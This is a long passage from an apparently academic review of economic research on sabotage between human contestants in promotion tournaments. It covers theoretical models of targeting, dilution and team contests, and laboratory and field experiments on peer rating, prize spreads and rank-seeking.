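If a single act hurts every rival equally, such as corrupting a database they all use, no rival gains from the harm done to another. The act therefore improves the saboteur's position as much as an equal amount of his own effort. He chooses 0.25 units of sabotage however many contestants there are, and each rival loses 0.25 units of output. The next table shows how much output each contestant loses to everyone else's sabotage.

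| Contestants | Cost depends on total sabotage | Separate cost for each rival | One act hits every rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 1 |

With five contestants, sabotage that hits everyone destroys the whole unit each produces. If the prize stayed fixed, sabotage per contestant would also fall in the last two columns, but only in proportion to effort.

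These examples assume that the first bit of sabotage costs almost nothing. If every unit also carries an expected penalty of 0.2, harming an individual rival stops being worthwhile once there are six contestants, because the benefit per unit has then fallen to 0.2. This is true whether the other costs depend on total sabotage or are separate for each rival. A unit of sabotage that harms all rivals at once is still worth 1, so the penalty reduces this kind of sabotage but does not stop it.

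In Amegashie's 2012 model, contestants can first raise a rival's cost of effort and then compete for the prize. The model has no general algebraic solution for many players, but Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in simulations nobody sabotages when the contest is large. This supports the logic of dilution for a different kind of sabotage, though it isn't evidence of how people behave.

Behavioural evidence on this point is scarce. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), in *How many winners are good to have?*, found in a laboratory experiment that the number of contestants had virtually no effect on either productive or destructive activity. The experiment does not test Konrad's dilution argument because, as Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, sabotage reduced the output of all opponents, so no rival could benefit from sabotage aimed at another. The result is also consistent with Harbring and Irlenbusch's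 own model, which predicted no effect.

In the crowdsourcing model of Riedl and colleagues, dilution has more effect on whether people sabotage than on how much they do. A contestant's chance of winning is his score divided by the sum of all scores. Suppose his score is 10, the sum is 100, and each unfairly low rating he gives takes 5 points from a rival. The first such rating raises his chance of winning from 10% to 10.53%, the next to 11.11% and the one after that to 11.76%. The gains grow from 0.53 to 0.58 to 0.65 percentage points because each rating takes 5 points from a smaller sum. Each rating has the same downside for him, so if the first is worthwhile, the others are too. Riedl and colleagues prove that a contestant will sabotage either all rivals of a given type or none of them.

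If the sum of scores doubles to 200 because more people enter, the first unfair rating raises his chance by only about 0.13 points, so he is less likely to give one in a larger contest. But if he has so little to lose that he still gives it, he also has more rivals to mark down. When ratings are anonymous, his reputation is not at risk, and a bad conscience may be the main thing still deterring him.

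Adding contestants also does little to dilute the gain from sabotage if they have no real chance of winning. Suppose that ten people with a 2% chance each replace Clara. Ben still has a chance of 0.3 and Anna 0.5, so harming Anna is still worth 0.15 to him, even though there are now twelve contestants instead of three. Dilution depends more on the number of serious contenders than on the total number of contestants. An employer who invites more applicants for a promotion would not protect the favourite from her closest rival unless some of the newcomers were good enough to win.

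Dilution also depends on saboteurs acting separately. If Ben and Clara agreed to act in their joint interest, they would value a unit of harm to Anna at 0.25, the sum of their gains. Anna values a unit of her own effort at the same amount.

### Sabotage in contests between groups

When teams compete, the weakest member of the opposing team can be the best target. Gürtler contrasts this with contests between individuals, in which it often pays to sabotage only the stronger participants. Amegashie explains that the result depends on assuming that each member's contribution has diminishing returns and that the members' contributions complement each other. Suppose a team's output is the square root of the product of its two members' contributions. If they contribute 9 and 4, the output is 6. Taking one unit from the stronger member reduces it to about 5.66, while taking one from the weaker member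 reduces it to about 5.20. If output were the sum of the two contributions, taking a unit from either member would reduce it by the same amount.

Sabotage can also change who does the work within a team. Dogan, Keskin and Saglam (2019), in *Sabotage in team contests*, find that some members of each team free-ride when sabotage is impossible. When members can sabotage particular opponents, there is a unique equilibrium in which everyone contributes. The discouragement effect therefore need not carry over from individuals to teams.

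Members of a group do not always want it to win. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, give the example of regions competing to host an airport, which would bring jobs to some residents and noise to others. Residents can campaign for their own region or against it. Campaigning against it is sabotage in a looser sense than in a promotion tournament, because these residents are not trying to beat a rival.

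In Baik and Lee's model, either the resident who would gain most in each region campaigns for the airport or the resident who would lose most in each region campaigns against it, and everyone else does nothing. Each unit of effort costs the same and has the same effect whoever supplies it, so the person with the most at stake continues until another unit is no longer worthwhile, and by then it is not worthwhile for anyone with less at stake. Adding residents with smaller stakes would therefore not increase the sabotage.

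In a lobbying contest without sabotage, total spending rises with the number of contestants. Amegashie notes that this may no longer hold when contestants can sabotage each other, because they have more reason to do so when there are few of them. Shinohara studied contests between teams whose members can sabotage their own teammates. Adding teams always increases the share of the prize's value that the contest uses up, with or without sabotage, but adding members to each team can raise or lower that share.

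## How expected sabotage changes who wins, who enters and who shows ability

Firms run promotion contests to find their most able people as well as to make everyone work. Sabotage can interfere with the first aim because the firm may promote someone who is mainly good at undermining colleagues. Münster also points out that if contestants mostly sabotage whoever is strongest, ability brings less of an advantage, and the firm learns less from the result.

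### How sabotage evens out the odds

In the extreme case, ability has no effect on who wins. Münster's Proposition 2 covers contests with one prize and at least three contestants who know each other's abilities. It makes three assumptions:

- every unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output, however much the victim has already suffered;
- the cost of a contestant's sabotage depends only on its total, not on how he divides it among his rivals;
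- the equilibrium is interior, meaning that everyone works and everyone sabotages every rival.

Each of the n contestants then wins with probability 1/n. Suppose instead that Anna were more likely to win than Ben while Clara was sabotaging both. Clara could improve her own chances with no extra effort by shifting a little of her sabotage from Ben to Anna, because harming the rival who is more likely to win helps her more. She would keep gaining from such shifts until Anna and Ben were equally likely to win. The same argument applies to any two contestants whom a third is sabotaging.

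Suppose Anna and Ben are equally able. Effort μ costs each of them μ²/2, and a total of S units of sabotage costs each of them S²/2. Both activities cost Clara 1.5 times as much. Luck takes the logit form, and the prize is 4.5, so an extra unit of effort is worth 1 to someone with a one-in-three chance of winning.

| | Anna and Ben, each | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sabotage committed | 0.5 | 0.33 |
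| Sabotage suffered | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Expected output | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Chance of winning | 33% | 33% |
| Chance if sabotage were impossible | 39% | 22% |

Anna and Ben put in 50% more effort than Clara but lose far more to sabotage, so all three end up level.

The result holds even when contestants differ a lot in ability. In an example with the same kind of costs, Münster shows that the equality holds until Clara's costs exceed 2.5 times the others'. Beyond that point nobody sabotages her, and the abler two stay ahead. The limit is lower in bigger contests, at about 1.6 with two able contestants and eight weaker ones.

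A weaker result still holds if the first two assumptions are relaxed, so that costs depend on how a contestant divides his sabotage or each further unit does less damage. Of any two contestants, the stronger is the one who would be ahead if only their own effort and their sabotage of each other counted. The other contestants destroy at least as much of the stronger one's output as of the weaker one's, but never enough to put the weaker one ahead. The equalizing effect need not appear in Chen's model, because the damage one saboteur does in that model depends on what the others do.

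Sabotage can also make the odds less equal. Two equally productive contestants would have the same chance of winning without sabotage, but may not if one is much better at it. If some people are easier to harm than others, the assumptions of Proposition 2 imply that a contestant's chance of winning depends only on how hard he is to harm. The firm would then promote people for withstanding sabotage, whether or not the job requires that ability.

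### Whether the ablest enter

In the example, Anna and Ben win no more often than Clara but spend more on effort and sabotage, so each expects a net payoff of 0.88, compared with 1.08 for Clara. If all three could earn 1 elsewhere, only Clara would enter. Without sabotage, Anna and Ben would each expect 1.17 and Clara 0.81, so only Anna and Ben would enter.

Münster concludes that a tournament may select one of the least able candidates with certainty, because nobody else applies. Whether this happens depends on how the cost of effort rises as people exert more of it. Ability lowers the cost of each unit of effort, but it also leads people to exert more. If output is proportional to effort and costs rise with the square or any other power of effort, the extra effort outweighs the saving, and more able contestants end up worse off than less able ones. With exponential costs the two effects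 cancel, and if costs rise steeply enough, more able contestants do better. The firm could attract the most able candidates with a large enough fixed payment for taking part, but it would then overpay everyone else. Sabotage also gives people less reason to acquire skills.

### A field experiment on choosing a contest

Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, tested whether workers avoid contests in which they expect sabotage. They had 630 experienced vegetable packers in rural West Bengal, India, work in groups of three, packing tomatoes into baskets for three minutes at a time. A worker's score was the number of tomatoes multiplied by a quality rating between 0 and 1, and the highest score won. All three main pay schemes divided 1,400 rupees among the group. The flattest paid the winner 600 and the other two 400 each, the middle one paid 800 and 300, and the steepest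 paid 1,000 and 200. A day's work in the area paid about 400 to 600 rupees.

Each worker tried two of the schemes with different partners, then chose one of them for a third round with others who had made the same choice. An outside expert counted and rated some workers' output. For the rest, the two rivals in the group did this, so they could sabotage a worker by recording too low a figure. The expert secretly scored those baskets too, and Dugar and Kamei measured sabotage as the gap between his figures and the rivals'. The table gives that gap for quality, in points out of 100.

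| Schemes offered | Chose the flatter one, expert judging | Chose the flatter one, peers judging | Quality gap, flatter scheme | Quality gap, steeper scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattest or middle | 1% | 43% | 9.6 | 19.6 |
| Flattest or steepest | 0% | 91% | 5.7 | 20.5 |
| Middle or steepest | 0% | 77% | 8.4 | 15.4 |

Almost everyone wanted the steeper scheme when the expert judged. When peers judged, most workers avoided the steepest scheme, though a majority still preferred the middle scheme to the flattest. Miscounting was rarer than harsh rating, perhaps because a count is easier to check. In the comparison of the flattest and steepest schemes, peers undercounted by about 1 tomato under the flattest and 4 under the steepest.

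Sabotage also affected output and who won. When the expert judged, workers packed 89 tomatoes under the flattest pay scheme and 103 under the steepest, and their average score rose from 73 to 87. Peer-judged workers also packed more under steep pay, but less carefully, so the expert's score for them rose only from 72 to 74. The scores their rivals gave them fell from 66 to 51. In about 30 to 40% of peer-judged groups, the peers' ranking differed from the expert's.

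Dugar and Kamei then made the steep scheme more lucrative for another 90 workers judged by their peers. It now paid the winner 1,250 rupees and the others 250, while the flat scheme paid 450 and 300. A loser therefore gave up only 50 rupees by choosing the steep scheme, and a winner gained 800. Even so, 60% chose the flat scheme. Under the steep scheme, peers had rated the quality of work at 45 on average, while the expert had rated it at 71.

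The three main peer-judged groups worked in December 2023 and the expert-judged ones in June and November 2024, in different villages, so some of the difference in choices could be due to place or season. The additional treatment helps to rule this out because it ran in the same month and village as the expert-judged choice between the flattest and steepest schemes, in which nobody chose the flattest.

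Simple theory doesn't explain why steep pay was popular under the expert. Average pay was the same under all three main schemes and the steeper ones made people work harder, so a worker who cared only about money and effort should have chosen the flattest scheme. Dugar and Kamei suggest that workers also enjoyed winning, though overconfidence would also explain the choice.

The experiment is good evidence that sabotage drives people away from steep contests, but it does not show that the most able leave first. In two of the three comparisons, workers whose scores rose more under steep pay were more likely to choose it, which if anything suggests the opposite. However, these regressions combine peer-judged and expert-judged workers without separately controlling for who judged them. In both comparisons, the expert-judged workers gained more from steep pay and all of them chose it, so the pattern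 may have little to do with ability.

### Holding back in early rounds

When a contest has several rounds, able people can enter and hide their ability instead of staying out. Gürtler and Münster (2010), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, study a two-round tournament with three players. In the final round, the others sabotage a leader more heavily if they can still catch her. Players who start level therefore neither work nor sabotage in the first round.

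The argument behind Proposition 2 suggests why. Suppose that three players, all as able as Anna in the earlier example, enter the final round and one of them has a head start. Each commits half a unit of sabotage. The two who are behind can direct all of theirs at the leader, which sets her back 1 unit, while her half unit sets each of them back a quarter of a unit. Any head start of up to 0.75 units therefore disappears, and the effort that went into building it is wasted.

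Gürtler and Münster find that if players start with different abilities, first-round sabotage may fall mainly on an underdog. Colleagues who undermine a weak performer early in a contest may therefore still be trying to win.

*Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) also finds that leaders attract more sabotage and that this weakens the incentive to work early in the tournament. Concealing the interim standings in the experiment increased productive effort, which is consistent with participants having held back to avoid becoming targets.

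Evidence from professional teams is less favourable to theories of multi-round contests. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* used a natural experiment to test for three predicted effects of being ahead or behind, including sabotage by leaders to protect their lead, and found no support for them. This casts doubt on how well such theories describe experienced competitors. The result is weaker evidence on whether leaders are the main victims of sabotage, which is a separate prediction.

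Showing ability can invite sabotage even when there is only one rival. Ishida (2006), in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, models two workers who compete in two periods and can work, sabotage or idle in each. Sabotage cancels the rival's work and takes somewhat more effort than working. Suppose an able worker produces 6 units by working and 3 by idling, while a less able one produces 3 and 1. A less able worker who works against an able one finishes 3 units behind. If he sabotages her instead, he produces 1 and she produces 3, so he finishes only 2 behind. Against another less able worker, he finishes level whether he works or sabotages, and working takes less effort. He therefore wants to sabotage only if he thinks his rival is able.

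The workers can see each other's output, so if both work in the first period, each learns how able the other is. When they are unevenly matched, the weaker one no longer wants to work in the second period. A prize large enough to make work worthwhile for him makes sabotage even more attractive. Ishida proves that, as a result, no contract can get everyone to work in both periods.

The employer can still prevent sabotage by accepting some idleness. A fast track ties more of the reward to the first period. This leaves too little at stake in the second to make sabotage worthwhile, but the less able stop working too. Late selection ties more of the reward to the second period. Able workers then idle in the first and produce 3 units, which makes them look like less able workers who are trying. This works only if able workers are rare enough that their rivals don't suspect them of being able anyway.

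Ishida suggests that fast tracks suit industries such as software, where much depends on a few outstanding people, and late selection suits car-making, where every task must be done equally well. He thinks this could explain why American firms often pick out stars early while many Japanese firms treat recruits alike for 10 to 15 years. He does not test the idea, and there are other explanations, such as the difficulty Japanese workers have in changing employers.

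### Contestants who refuse to sabotage

So far every contestant has been willing to sabotage when it benefits them. Klunover (2020), in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, studies how contestants who refuse on principle to sabotage (doves) fare against those who are willing to (hawks). In his model, two doves and two hawks of equal ability enter a knockout tournament with a single prize, and each dove meets a hawk in the semi-finals.

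Doves, who do not sabotage, win more often than hawks in this model. Each extra unit of productive effort costs the same, so a contestant who loses output to sabotage finds it worthwhile to replace all of it. Hawks and doves therefore have equal chances in the final. A hawk still sabotages there because doing so would improve her odds if her opponent did not respond. A dove avoids the cost of sabotage, so reaching the final is worth more to her and she competes harder in the semi-final.

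In one of Klunover's examples, the prize is 80 and a contestant's chance of winning a match is her share of the two players' combined effort after sabotage. A hawk in the final spends about 0.67 to destroy 2 units of her opponent's effort. A place in the final is worth about 19.1 to a dove and 18.4 to a hawk, and the doves win 53.4% of the semi-finals. Each finalist is equally likely to win, so the overall winner is also a dove 53.4% of the time. With three hawks and one dove, the dove has a better chance than any single hawk.

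The result requires a prize large enough for everyone to work and for the hawks to sabotage in every match. It also depends on effort having a constant cost, since a dove whose costs rose as she worked harder might not replace everything she lost. The doves' advantage can also be tiny. In a second example, which adds luck to performance, they win only 50.5% of the time.

Doves win more often than hawks but have lower expected payoffs, because in the semi-finals each dove has to make up for a hawk's sabotage while the hawk has none to make up for. In the first example, the expected payoff after all costs is about 3.5 for a dove and 3.8 for a hawk. In the second example, the figures are about 0.9 and 2.3.

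## Laboratory experiments with prizes at stake

The contestants in these models sabotage each other when they expect to gain from it. Real people may hold back out of decency, or do harm that gains them nothing. Finding out requires data on who harmed whom, but people who sabotage their colleagues try to hide it. Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that there are hardly any field studies outside sport because sabotage is so rarely recorded. In a laboratory, the experimenter can give participants a way to harm each other, decide how much to charge them for it, and count how often they use it. She also sets the prizes and how much luck affects the outcome, so she can work out what a purely self-interested participant would do and compare that with what people do.

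### Three ways of measuring sabotage

In most experiments, participants choose one number for effort and another for sabotage instead of doing actual work. They pay for both according to a fixed schedule, and a computer calculates the damage to their rivals. This makes the results easy to compare with a model, but picking a number on a screen may not feel much like harming someone.

In a more realistic design, participants do a real task and can pay to destroy part of a rival's output, so the victim loses something that took effort to make.

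Experimenters can also compare participants' reports on each other's work with a neutral judge's, as Dugar and Kamei did with the vegetable packers. Misreporting a rival's work resembles office politics, where the work may be intact but the boss hears that it is poor. It also lets the saboteur tell himself that he is giving an honest opinion. But people make honest mistakes and differ in their standards, so the experimenter needs to know how they rate each other when they have nothing to gain.

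### Larger prize spreads

Lazear's model predicts that a larger prize spread leads to more sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005), in *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection*, studied groups in which an employer and several workers interacted repeatedly. In this and a later experiment, higher prizes for winners led to more effort and more sabotage. But the higher prizes also raised total pay, so the workers could have been responding to either the spread or the total.

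In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put them in groups of one employer and three workers. Each group stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, the employer could offer total pay of 300 or 600 talers, a laboratory currency worth half a euro cent per taler. The employer separately chose whether the winner would get 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 talers more than each of the two losers.

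Each worker then chose between 0 and 100 units of effort and between 0 and 50 units of sabotage. Exerting e units of effort cost e²/70 talers, and s units of sabotage cost s²/20 talers. Each unit of sabotage took one unit of output from both rivals, and luck added or subtracted up to 60 units. The worker with the highest output won.

In equilibrium, one more unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120, which is worth 1.6 talers when the prize spread is 192 talers. A unit of sabotage is worth the same, because it sets both rivals back by one unit. A self-interested worker supplies 56 units of effort and 16 units of sabotage, since at those levels another unit of either would cost him 1.6 talers.

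The next table compares these predictions with the estimated effect of widening the spread by 100 talers.

| Change per worker | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +29.2 | +11.0 |
| Sabotage | +8.3 | +4.1 |
| Output | +12.5 | +3.0 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize spread, and the level of total pay did not affect either increase. This confirms the direction of Lazear's prediction, but both responses were less than half as large as the model implies.

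Effort fell further short of the prediction than sabotage did, which was bad for the employer because each worker had two rivals sabotaging him. Compared with equal pay, the largest spread raised effort by about 21 units and sabotage by about 8. Each worker therefore lost about 16 more units to his rivals, and his output rose by only about 5, a statistically insignificant increase. The model predicted that output would rise by 24.

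Participants responded weakly to prizes partly because they were already working without them. Under equal pay, a self-interested worker would supply neither effort nor sabotage, but workers in the main version of the experiment supplied about 25 units of effort and 6 of sabotage. Some of the effort looks like gratitude. When the employer offered the higher total, workers supplied about 9 more units of effort at any given spread, although they would receive the extra money whatever they did.

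The workers did not reduce their sabotage in return for the higher pay. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that both working harder and giving up sabotage would reciprocate the employer's generosity, but working harder improves a worker's chance of winning, while giving up sabotage lowers it. Goodwill may therefore fail to prevent sabotage even if it makes people work harder.

### Whether employers still choose tournaments

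A self-interested employer in this experiment should always offer the lower total and the largest spread, because in the model the extra effort outweighs the extra sabotage. This was the most common contract in a version without sabotage, where employers chose some form of tournament about 85% of the time, but not in any version that allowed sabotage.

The employers were probably right to be wary. They received 3 talers for each unit of output, so in the model, moving from equal pay to the largest spread would earn them another 216 talers a round from their three workers. The estimated increase in output was worth only about 42. Still, most employers kept using tournaments. When workers could sabotage but not communicate, employers chose unequal prizes more often than equal pay.

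Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a similar result from an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Huffman (2008), in which two workers competed and each could either destroy all of the other's output or leave it alone. Workers sabotaged less often when the prize spread was small, and employers chose smaller spreads when sabotage was possible. In both experiments, participants acting as employers moved towards the pay compression that Lazear recommends. Lazear derived this recommendation for an employer who can foresee how workers will behave, while these employers could learn it at least partly by watching the results.

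### Naming sabotage and talking about it

The main version of the experiment used neutral language. Participants were "type I" or "type II" players, and the workers chose a "number A" and a "number B". In a second version, Harbring and Irlenbusch called the players employers and employees and labelled the two choices "work" and "sabotage". In a third, they kept the neutral language but let all four members of a group send messages that the whole group could read. The table gives averages per worker.

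| | Neutral wording | "Sabotage" named | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 34.3 | 35.0 | 43.6 |
| Sabotage | 9.5 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Sabotage under equal pay | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Sabotage under unequal prizes | 11.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Output | 15.4 | 20.8 | 34.7 |

Calling sabotage by its name reduced it by about a quarter overall. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that this may explain why corporate codes of conduct devote so much space to warning employees against uncooperative behaviour. But when workers competed for unequal prizes, sabotage fell only from 11.0 to 9.9 units, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label seems to have mainly discouraged sabotage that workers had no financial reason to commit.

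Messages had a larger effect. Output more than doubled, largely because groups agreed on a different kind of contract. In almost half of all rounds, the employer offered the higher total and divided it equally, and the workers responded with high effort and little sabotage. Employers and workers both earned more than without messages.

These agreements depended on the relationship continuing. In the last round, when nobody had anything more to lose by breaking a promise, the messages no longer had a detectable effect on effort or sabotage. This fits the earlier argument that repetition can substitute for enforcement. The experiment also partly answers the worry that workers who can agree not to sabotage will agree not to work either. The workers never discussed withholding effort, but the employer could read every message, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have said in private.

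### When peers judge the work

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had participants do real work and judge each other's results. They recruited 160 students and put them in groups of eight to prepare letters for 30 minutes. For each letter, a student filled in a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

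Each student then counted the envelopes in each of the other students' boxes and rated the quality of one randomly chosen envelope from each box on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same. To get a neutral assessment, Carpenter and colleagues hired a US Postal Service letter carrier to count all the envelopes and judge whether they could be delivered.

Under the piece rate, a student earned $1 per envelope, multiplied by its quality rating. The tournaments added a bonus of $25 for the student with the highest score. In one tournament only the supervisor's assessment counted, and in the other the score was the average of the supervisor's assessment and those of the seven peers. The table shows output per student.

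| | Piece rate | Tournament, supervisor judges | Tournament, peers judge too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by peers | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

When only the supervisor judged, the bonus raised output by about one envelope. When peers judged too, students finished fewer envelopes than they did with no bonus, and the quality was lower. Output fell only when the judges were also competing for the bonus. Carpenter and colleagues also ran a piece rate in which peers' ratings affected pay, and found no significant difference from the ordinary piece rate, so the table combines the two.

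This is the best laboratory evidence for the discouragement effect. Theory predicts the effect here but not in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, where sabotage subtracts a fixed amount from output. If a peer rates envelopes at 0.6 instead of 0.8, each one adds a quarter less to the score he reports, so finishing another is worth less.

Carpenter and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they had expected their output to be reported correctly. Only 60% of those in the peer-judged tournament had, compared with 88% of all participants. Students who expected accurate reports produced about 4.7 more quality-adjusted envelopes than those who didn't. When the analysis controls for these expectations, output is no longer lower in the peer-judged tournament than under the piece rate.

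This suggests that students worked less because they expected unfair reports. But Carpenter and colleagues asked about these expectations after the work and the judging. A student who had been careless might have remembered expecting a bad report, and one who had just marked down seven rivals might have assumed that they would do the same to him. The drop in output between treatments is more reliable because it does not depend on these answers. An experiment that varied what participants were told about their judges would test the explanation better.

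Students sabotaged each other far less than pure self-interest implies. A false report did not lower a student's own pay under the formula, so the best strategy was to report that every rival had finished no envelopes. Of roughly 280 counts in the peer-judged tournament, only 9 were zero, and nearly half were correct. Students were more willing to understate quality. They rated the work of a rival who had finished the same number of envelopes about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier did. Carpenter and colleagues had expected this because a harsh opinion is easier to justify than a wrong count.

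Students mainly under-reported the output of rivals who had produced more than they had themselves. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a student would report a rival who was four envelopes ahead as only three ahead. This is consistent with Münster's prediction that the strongest rivals are the main targets, although each student was comparing a rival with himself and may not have known who was leading the group. Men and women did not differ detectably in how much they under-reported.

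Some of the under-reporting had no financial motive. In the tournament that only the supervisor judged, peers' reports affected nobody's pay, but they were still about one quality-adjusted envelope below the letter carrier's. The gap was about two envelopes when the reports counted. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that emotion accounts for 47% of the sabotage and strategy for the rest. That estimate is too precise, because the smaller gap is only marginally significant and the calculation assumes that the effects of the two motives add up. But competition seems to have made students harsher even when harshness could not help them, since under the piece rate they were slightly more generous than the letter carrier.

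### Mixed abilities and retaliation

In the experiment by Harbring and colleagues mentioned earlier, sabotage raised the victim's cost of effort. Three contestants first chose a low or high level of sabotage against each of the others. They then learned everyone's resulting cost of effort and chose how much effort to exert. A contestant's chance of winning was his share of total effort.

Suppose that all three contestants in such a contest start with the same cost per unit of effort, and one of them raises a rival's cost by 50%. In equilibrium, the victim reduces her effort by 63%, and her chance of winning falls from 33% to 14%. The saboteur's chance rises to 43%, and so does the third contestant's, although she took no part in the sabotage.

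Harbring and colleagues gave some participants lower costs of effort than others, making them favourites, and varied how many favourites each contest had. Theory predicts that everyone chooses the high level of sabotage against every opponent, however many favourites there are. Instead, the less able contestants sabotaged favourites less when there were more of them. Harbring and colleagues interpret this as resignation. A contestant may think it worth trying to hold back one strong opponent but see little point when there are two.

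Münster's model of targeting assumes that contestants keep calculating even when their chances are poor. If people give up instead, weaker contestants facing several strong candidates may sabotage less than the model implies.

Contestants sabotaged less when their victims would learn who had done it, perhaps because they feared revenge. Harbring and colleagues found that victims who knew who had sabotaged them did retaliate. Fear of revenge may also explain why Vandegrift and Yavas found less frequent sabotage when the same contestants stayed paired. An employer who makes sabotage easier to trace could therefore reduce it overall, but might also start some feuds.

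### How far the results carry over to workplaces

A participant who sees a sabotage option on the screen may use it because the experimenter seems to expect it, or just to see what happens. The 5.7 units of sabotage under equal pay suggest that this is a real problem, since those workers paid to harm others even though they had no prize to win. The 11 units under unequal prizes should therefore not all be treated as a response to incentives.

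But curiosity does not explain why sabotage increases with the prize. Average sabotage was 5.3 units higher under unequal prizes than under equal pay when the instructions used neutral wording, and 7.6 units higher when they called it sabotage. This comparison is rough, because the employers chose the contracts and different groups chose differently. Still, it gives no sign that participants stop responding to prizes once they understand that they are doing something wrong.

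The envelope experiment is less open to this objection. Its participants had a legitimate reason to report on each other, and those who misreported did so on their own initiative. They had also spent half an hour on a tedious task and were judging work that others in the room had done by hand. Carpenter and colleagues used real work partly because picking a number involves none of the fatigue or boredom of a job.

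The stakes in number-choosing experiments are usually low. Harbring and Irlenbusch's participants earned an average of €19.40 for about two hours, and the largest prize spread was worth 96 cents a round. In the envelope experiment, the $25 bonus was more than twice what a typical student earned from the piece rate. It is hard to say whether higher stakes would increase or reduce sabotage. A promotion is worth far more than $25, but an employee caught sabotaging a colleague may be fired, and the harm to the colleague is also much greater.

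Anonymity probably makes people more willing to sabotage. Participants in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment never learned who else was in their group, and nobody could fire or shun them. The results of Harbring and colleagues suggest that sabotage would be less common where victims can identify the culprit. But much workplace sabotage is secret, and an anonymous experiment is a reasonable model of that. The envelope experiment falls in between, since the students worked in the same room and knew one or two of the others on average.

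Most participants in these experiments were also students, who may have little experience of being ranked against colleagues they depend on. The strongest evidence against this concern comes from Dugar and Kamei's vegetable packers, experienced workers competing for more than a day's pay, who under-reported their rivals' work in much the same way. But steep pay still led the packers to pack more, though less carefully, whereas the students produced fewer and worse envelopes. The evidence that peer judging lowers quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces output.

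None of these experiments can show how common sabotage is in workplaces, because the experimenter decides how easy sabotage is. If Harbring and Irlenbusch had doubled its cost, the predicted amount at the largest prize spread would have been 8 units instead of 16. They caution that laboratory findings may not transfer one-to-one to organizations. An employer can more safely rely on the direction of the effects than on their size, particularly for sabotage that is hard to detect and carries no formal penalty.

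## Sabotage for rank alone

An employer who has seen sabotage rise with the prize spread might pay everyone the same but keep publishing the ranking as a free way to encourage work. In the models described so far, this would end sabotage because coming first would be worth nothing, but sabotage might continue if people also care about rank itself. Harm done only for rank falls outside Chowdhury and Gürtler's definition of sabotage, which requires a material benefit, but it still improves the standing of the person who does it and reduces the employer's output just as much.

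### An experiment with equal pay

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) tested this with 585 students in Rennes and Lyon. In each of ten periods, students had up to two minutes to turn numbers into letters using a key on the screen. Everyone earned €1 a period regardless of output, and each cubicle had magazines for anyone who preferred to read. The students worked in groups of three, which the computer reshuffled every period.

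In the baseline version, students saw only their own output. In the ranking version, they also saw their co-workers' output at the end of each period, so they knew who had come first and last. Two further versions let students pay to change the ranking after seeing it, at 5 cents per unit of output. In one, they could add up to 20 units to their own recorded output. In the other, they could take up to 20 units from each co-worker, who would see the loss but not who had caused it. When groups changed, students in every version with a ranking also saw how often their new co-workers had come first or last in earlier periods.

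A student who cared only about money would do no work and buy nothing. The next table shows what happened.

| | Units produced | Units recorded at the end | Did no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 23.2 | 23.2 | 7.8% |
| Ranking | 28.8 | 28.8 | 0.6% |
| Ranking, can buy output | 28.1 | 29.0 | 6.2% |
| Ranking, can sabotage | 25.5 | 25.1 | 8.2% |

Showing the ranking raised output by about a quarter, but the chance to sabotage reduced that gain by two thirds. Charness and colleagues write that this "totally offsets" the benefit of feedback. That overstates the effect on average output, although the remaining gain is only marginally significant.

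Sabotage itself destroyed only about 0.4 units per student per period. The other 3.3 units of the loss came from students doing less work. Each unit a student lost to sabotage lowered her output in the next period by about a quarter of a unit, far too little to explain the drop. Most of the drop probably came from students who expected sabotage or disliked working where it was allowed.

The basic model predicts no such discouragement effect, because the sabotage subtracted a fixed amount from output. The effect may have arisen because students chose their victims after seeing everyone's output, so getting ahead could make a student a target, as in the theory of multi-round contests.

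Some students also saw a gold medal symbol next to the best performer's result and a donkey hat next to the worst performer's. The table below shows how many students used the options to change the ranking.

| | Sabotage | Sabotage, with symbols | Extra output | Extra output, with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used it at least once | 25 of 72 | 37 of 72 | 21 of 60 | 31 of 75 |
| Used it in a given period | 7% | 14% | 15% | 15% |
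| Average units bought per period | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Between a third and a half of the students gave up money at least once to change a ranking that paid them nothing, though most of them did so only occasionally. The medals and donkey hats more than doubled sabotage, but when students could not alter the ranking, they produced about three units less with these symbols than without them. Charness and colleagues had expected a trivial reward to discourage some people from working. They suggest that the symbols did this while also provoking the more competitive students.

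### Who sabotaged whom

Students who were not in first place sabotaged more, and they mainly targeted the person directly above them. They also sabotaged co-workers they had tied with. In a contest with a single prize, someone in last place gains little by overtaking only the person in second. The students' choices make more sense if every place has some value, including not being last.

They also sabotaged others more after sabotage had reduced their own output. Since the groups changed every period and saboteurs were anonymous, their new victims were usually not the people who had sabotaged them.

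Students sabotaged less when everyone in their group came from the same school, but they bought more extra output for themselves. They seem to have been more eager to beat people like themselves, but less willing to harm them.

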